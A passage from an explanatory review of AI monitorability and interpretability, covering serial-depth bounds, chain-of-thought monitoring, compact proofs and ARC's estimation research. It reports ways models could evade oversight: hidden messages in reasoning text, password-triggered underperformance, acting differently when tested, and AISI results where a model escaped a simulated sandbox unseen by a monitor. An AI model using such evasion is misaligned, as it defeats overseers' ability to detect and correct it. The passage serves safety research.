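DiffusionGemma's vectors fail the second condition, so the model has a high NLS depth despite the evidence from Engels and colleagues. Sheffield and colleagues consider work like theirs worthwhile but expect it to become less effective as models grow. They also disagree with Brown-Cohen and colleagues about models that feed back a weighted mixture of several tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, while Sheffield and colleagues treat it as unreadable because pre-training didn't include such mixtures. For a model that takes 1,000 such steps, the resulting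 bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

NLS depth doesn't rise even if ordinary training garbles a model's written reasoning so badly that nobody can follow it. The researchers chose this deliberately, because a company can't know before training whether the text will stay legible, and a rule requiring clean English would encourage companies to train for it directly. The text might then look fine without reflecting the model's actual reasoning.

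A high count does not necessarily mean more hidden reasoning. In the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each of the 61 layers runs two repeated normalisations of 100 steps each, which add 12,200 steps to the count. Each normalisation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it cannot do any complicated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition. However, they find the high depth of another open model, Kimi-K3, somewhat concerning because it comes from a recurrent form of attention that carries learned information.

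Test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while it works on an answer, is also disputed. Sheffield and colleagues count these updates towards opaque serial depth because they can carry unreadable information from the last layer back to the first. They accept that others might exempt the simplest versions, in which the model only learns to predict the text it is reading.

### What an auditor can conclude from the bound

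An auditor who accepts the bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and agrees that its tokens are readable can rule out any chain of more than 4,490 dependent operations between two tokens. To rule out a particular activity, such as planning a theft without writing anything down, the auditor also needs to know that it requires a longer chain than that. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve certain planning problems, but these results describe how the required depth grows with the size of a problem, not how many steps a particular plan takes. There is also no established way to convert a number of additions and multiplications into thinking time.

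The bound gives no information about what the model does within that limit. The four-coordinate network's multiplication, Claude's line-break count and the recall of two facts all fit into a single pass. A planted rule such as "underperform unless the prompt contains this password" needs very little depth, so even a tight bound would not exclude the behaviours in the auditing games.

The bound also assumes that written tokens mean what they appear to mean. A transformer can in principle hide undetectable messages in its text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do so would eventually work. Such a model could use hidden messages to connect thousands of passes, while the measure would count only one pass.

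Researchers can test for this by rewording the chain of thought without changing its meaning. If the model performs as well as before, it probably didn't depend on a code in the original wording. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the rewording has to be frequent, because a model could take several hidden steps and then state the result in plain words. The test could also miss a code that the model rarely uses, and rewording can lower performance for harmless reasons, for example by removing words that express doubt.

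Text can be incomplete even if it contains no code. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity and separates which steps a model took from why it gave its answer. For example, a model might have to write out a long calculation to get it right, without having to write out its reason for choosing that calculation.

### How much models do without written steps

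Recent models do much more than earlier ones within the limit that opaque serial depth sets on hidden computation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

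In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve only problems that take those students up to about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for Astra to succeed half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved many of the tasks almost perfectly. To get a usable curve, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail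 all of them. Without this assumption, the estimate was 2.5 hours. Astra improved greatly on tasks that require steps in sequence. On one that involves following a chain of lookups, it scored 100 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5.

The depth of OpenAI's models seems to have changed much less. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, if those were shallower than GPT-4. But the difficulty of the mathematics that models can do without writing has increased more than sixfold, even compared with recent models, while depth has stayed at no more than twice GPT-4's. Earlier models may have used only a small part of the depth available to them.

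In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared models from GPT-5 to Astra and found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely follows improvements in pre-training. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers also linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought.

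Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. This may not make them harder to monitor, because in Wang and colleagues' study, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests.

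Another AISI experiment tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor saw only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI considers monitoring still useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A depth limit can help guarantee only the second of these conditions.

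## Proving what a small transformer does, and what stops the proof from scaling

A limit on depth holds for every prompt, but it permits any computation that fits within it. To rule out a particular computation, an auditor has to show something about what the network does. The auditor could make any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. These tools found nothing on these inputs.
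2. Nothing of a stated kind affects the output on these inputs.
3. Nothing of a stated kind affects the output on any input.

Most audits end with the first claim, and its value depends on how often the tools miss something that is there. In the four-coordinate network, the first claim can be true while the second is false. Before the multiplying layer, all three lenses give 50/50 on every input, yet flipping the sign of the stored value a at that point reverses the answer.

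The second claim requires interventions, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Showing that no component matters takes many interventions, because a network can compensate for the loss of a single one. To show that no combination of neurons within a set of 12 affects an answer, a researcher has to remove each of the 4,095 possible combinations, which is feasible. With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to test.

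Testing cannot establish the third claim, even for short texts. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, so only a proof can cover them all. Some methods give partial guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Hadad and colleagues certifying that a given circuit stays faithful to the network under small changes to the input. This guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but all are close to ones the researchers chose.

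### The largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the third claim by proving how accurate some small transformers are over all their possible inputs. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no feed-forward block and 32 coordinates in its residual stream. The researchers trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

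Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that, for any network with this architecture, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The simplest calculation runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. It requires no understanding of the network, but each number added to the input would multiply the number of sequences by 64.

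To shorten the proof, the researchers first worked out how the network finds the largest number. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 20, 5, 31, 12, the number 31 gets about 800,000 times as much attention as 20, so the head copies 31.

This structure allows one check to cover many sequences. Suppose we want to know whether some wrong answer scores higher than 31. Each number t in the sequence contributes c(t), its attention weight before normalisation times the amount by which it favours the wrong answer when the head attends to it. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the wrong answer wins only if

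c(20) + c(5) + c(31) + c(12) > 0

But this sum is the average of two others:

2c(20) + c(31) + c(12) and 2c(5) + c(31) + c(12)

These belong to the sequences 20, 20, 31, 12 and 5, 5, 31, 12. If the network answers both correctly, the two sums are negative for every wrong answer, and so is their average. The network must then also be right on the original sequence. So the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number must be treated separately because the head's attention weights depend on it. The order does have a small effect in the real networks, so the proof uses the worst order for each combination.

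The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Because the researchers also calculated some tables once and reused them, the proof needed only about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than before. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. It loses the other 4.6 points because it counts a sequence as wrong whenever any check covering it fails.

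### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Five of them show the trade-off between length and strength:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: runs every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Worst case over all much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
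| The same, without regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Attention simplified to mostly one direction | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully. The exhaustive proof explains nothing, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers in total. Proofs that use more understanding of the network tend to be shorter.

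The third and fourth rows differ only in how the proof adds up terms. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between −10 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. But if we minimize each part separately, we get −10 and −11, which add up to −21, because we have used a different value of y in each part. If we first move −y into the first part, that part becomes zero and the bound is −1. In the proofs, regrouping terms like this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation. It works because the researchers knew which quantities hardly vary.

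The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the proofs simplify the attention scores to a single direction that measures how large a number is. When that direction accounted for more of a network's attention scores, the guarantee was usually stronger, even for proofs of the same length. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true, because the general argument holds for every network of this type. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from other methods. This is useful when several explanations pass the same swap tests, as they did in the small Boolean networks, although more than one may produce a good proof.

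Even so, a guarantee of 95.3 percent does not establish the third claim, because it allows errors on about 790,000 sequences. If someone had trained the network to give a wrong answer on one secret sequence, the short proof could still succeed. The exhaustive check would find that sequence, but unlike the other proofs, it cannot scale.

These transformers have no feed-forward blocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that have them, trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. Earlier work on such networks described the feed-forward block by evaluating it on every possible input, which does not explain how the block works. This paper explains the block as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by a sum.

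### Why small errors become large ones

When Gross and colleagues zeroed the position-dependent part of the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. This is good evidence that the part is unimportant, but not proof that it never matters. In a proof, we must assume that every unexplained part takes the worst value the known facts allow.

These worst cases add up quickly. Suppose a vector with 1,024 coordinates has an error of up to ε in each, and the network multiplies it by a matrix whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32. Each new coordinate is a sum of 1,024 terms. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical error stays at about

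√1,024 × ε/32 = ε

If all the signs are as bad as possible, the error is

1,024 × ε/32 = 32ε

After four such matrices, the typical error is still ε, but the worst-case bound has grown to 32⁴ε, about a million times as large.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their model's attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and one direction in this product is about 600 times as strong as the next, so simplifying the whole product to that direction causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors cancel, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.

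They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will get worse in larger networks, which have more layers for errors to pass through. The problem also affects features and circuits found by other methods. An account that explains 99 percent of a layer's output leaves an error that may be harmless in every test and still make a proof impossible.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

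The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has tried to find out how large a trained network researchers can explain completely. Its test cases, published in January 2026 and described in *AlgZoo*, are networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The researchers have spent most of their time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

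For a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, they built a perfect network by hand. It has two hidden neurons:

after the first number: (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀))

after the second number: (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The second line follows from the first because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for every x, so the network can recover x₀ and compare it with x₁. This short proof shows, for infinitely many inputs, that the output favours the second position by 2(x₀ − x₁), which is positive exactly when x₁ is the smaller number.

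A trained network with the same 10 parameters works similarly, but its weights don't match perfectly, and it gets about one in 13,000 lists wrong, a rate the researchers derived from the weights. The network divides the inputs into six regions and applies a different linear rule in each. In two of the regions, the rule weighs the two numbers equally to within one part in 2¹¹, and the remaining difference accounts for the errors.

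ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by how much coincidence it leaves unexplained. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses 14 facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 about which number counts for more in a region. Each fact counts as one bit, like the result of a coin toss. The two near-matches, each to one part in 2¹¹, add 11 bits apiece, for a total of 40. Nothing is left to explain if training had to put about 40 bits of selection into the network to make it this accurate, which the researchers find plausible.

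The researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles lists of three. Even for this network, checking every region separately would take too long to count as an explanation, so they used approximate symmetries between regions.

The researchers did not succeed with a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It applies 16 neurons at each of ten steps, so a complete case-by-case check could involve up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. They found clear roles for five of the neurons. One stores the largest number up to a recent step, and another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third holds the gap between the maximum so far and the latest number, and two more hold the same kind of gap with one recent position left out of the maximum. Leaving out a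 position helps because, if it held the largest number, the maximum of the others is the second-largest. The other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers could not turn their partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

ARC's standard is stricter than that of most interpretability studies. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights, that is at least as good as one obtained by testing random lists with the same amount of computation. This standard is more relevant to an audit because an unexplained neuron could do anything, though many researchers would consider five correctly identified neurons a success. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

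### Hardness in the worst case

Such proofs are hard to scale partly because verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU neurons is NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017). If a network violates a property on some input, anyone who has that input can check this quickly. But no known method can always find such an input, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method is possible.

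The proof is hard to scale because each ReLU neuron can be either active or inactive (giving zero). Once we know the state of every neuron, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Many of these may be impossible. For example, the two neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) can never both be active.

Katz and colleagues used this in their program, which considers the two states of a neuron separately only when it has to. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Although 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states were possible in principle, the program proved several properties, including that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

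This is an example of the third claim because it covers every input of the stated kind. But the property concerns a few measurable quantities, such as distance and speed. No one has a comparable definition of "plans to deceive the user" in terms of a language model's inputs and outputs, so a faster program alone would not make such a property provable.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour. They studied feed-forward networks, which are also a component of transformers. Three of their questions show how the difficulty varies:

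| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that gives the network's answer by itself? | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂-complete) |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any k of these neurons? | coNP-complete | At least as hard |
| Which circuit gives the network's answer and contains one neuron it cannot do without? | Fast | Unknown |

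The second question is a precise version of the second and third audit claims. It is coNP-complete for one input because one harmful removal is easy to check, but confirming that none exists may require ruling out every combination. The calculation is manageable if the list of suspect neurons is short, as with the 12 at the start of this section.

For the first question, covering every input is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it doesn't fail on any untested input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour on the test data and fail elsewhere. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest doesn't make the problem easier in general. Neither does keeping the network shallow, so a low opaque serial depth doesn't make a network easy to explain.

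The third question can be answered quickly because it is less demanding. You can remove neurons one at a time until the network's answer changes. The last neuron removed is necessary to the circuit that remained just before its removal, but other neurons in that circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues think that common automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, mostly solve this easier problem.

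If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, these results rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network. They don't show that any particular network is hard to analyse. Deliberate concealment is a separate obstacle, because under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can find.

### Trained networks and networks built for checking

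Ordinary training may produce networks whose structure makes them easier to analyse than the worst case, such as the aircraft networks and the transformers that find the largest number. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think the experimental evidence so far points the other way, because automated methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. The network with 432 parameters was also difficult to analyse, although nobody designed it to be and its task is simple.

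A developer can also choose a network that is easier to check. ARC's hand-built networks for finding the second-largest number in a list are easier to explain and more accurate than the trained ones. For lists of three, the hand-built network is 99.99 percent accurate and the trained one is 98.5 percent accurate. For lists of ten, the figures are 99 and 95.3 percent, although the hand-built network uses 22 neurons and the trained one uses 16. But the researchers could build these networks only because they knew a method for the task. No one knows how to write out a language model's weights by hand, so developers of large models have to settle for partial measures, such as an architecture with a known limit on hidden steps.

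Another option is to watch the network train and record each new structure as it appears. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes this and concedes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. An auditor who followed the whole training run would have information that may no longer be recoverable from the finished weights. This requires the developer's cooperation from the start, so it would not help with a model that someone else has already trained. The researcher also acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way.

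### Estimates where proofs fail

For many purposes, an auditor might need only a reliable estimate that something happens less than once in a trillion uses, rather than a proof that it never happens. Ordinary testing cannot provide such an estimate. If a million random prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be about three in a million, or 3,000 harmful answers a day for a model that handles a billion requests daily.

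Knowing a network's structure can make it possible to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If the network contains a mechanism that makes them occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

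Such estimates avoid the worst-case growth of errors because they assume unexplained terms are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the example with 1,024 coordinates, the expected error stays at ε. However, the result is no longer a guarantee.

ARC also wants to avoid trusting a model's behaviour on tests. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on each of the 100 that are tested. Ordinary sampling would put the average output close to 1. But if a simple analysis of the weights had given an average of zero, ARC's kind of estimator would add only the 100 known cases and give 100/2ⁿ. It would go higher only if given a structural reason why other inputs should also produce 1. This matters if a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

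Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the average output of a feed-forward network with random weights can be estimated without running the network on test inputs. Their method follows a distribution of inputs through the layers. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard bell curve, we can directly calculate the neuron's average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The full method also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve.

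On networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling, measured by squared error for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as accurate. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With as much computing as about 5,700 test runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 percent, whereas sampling that many runs would usually find no cases.

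These results don't yet apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random, or to inputs such as real conversations, which follow no simple formula. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve the method, calls the extension to trained networks "remarkably hard". The contest therefore starts with random networks. Its later rounds offer at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

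Even a good estimator could miss the behaviour that matters most. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the problem that an explanation has limited room. It would have to cover scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, even if this contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, and it should leave out the many other things that contribute nothing. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the group now had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

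An estimate also applies only to the distribution of inputs the auditor specified. A password that appears once in 10³⁰ random prompts contributes almost nothing to the average, but a person who knows it can use it every time. To cover this case, the auditor would have to include prompts from people trying to trigger the behaviour.

These explanations need not be readable. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person, so an algorithm would turn it into an estimate. ARC hopes that finding the explanation would take no more computing than training the network, which would roughly double the total computing needed. Such an explanation could be used to estimate the probability of a harmful answer without showing which layer computes that answer.
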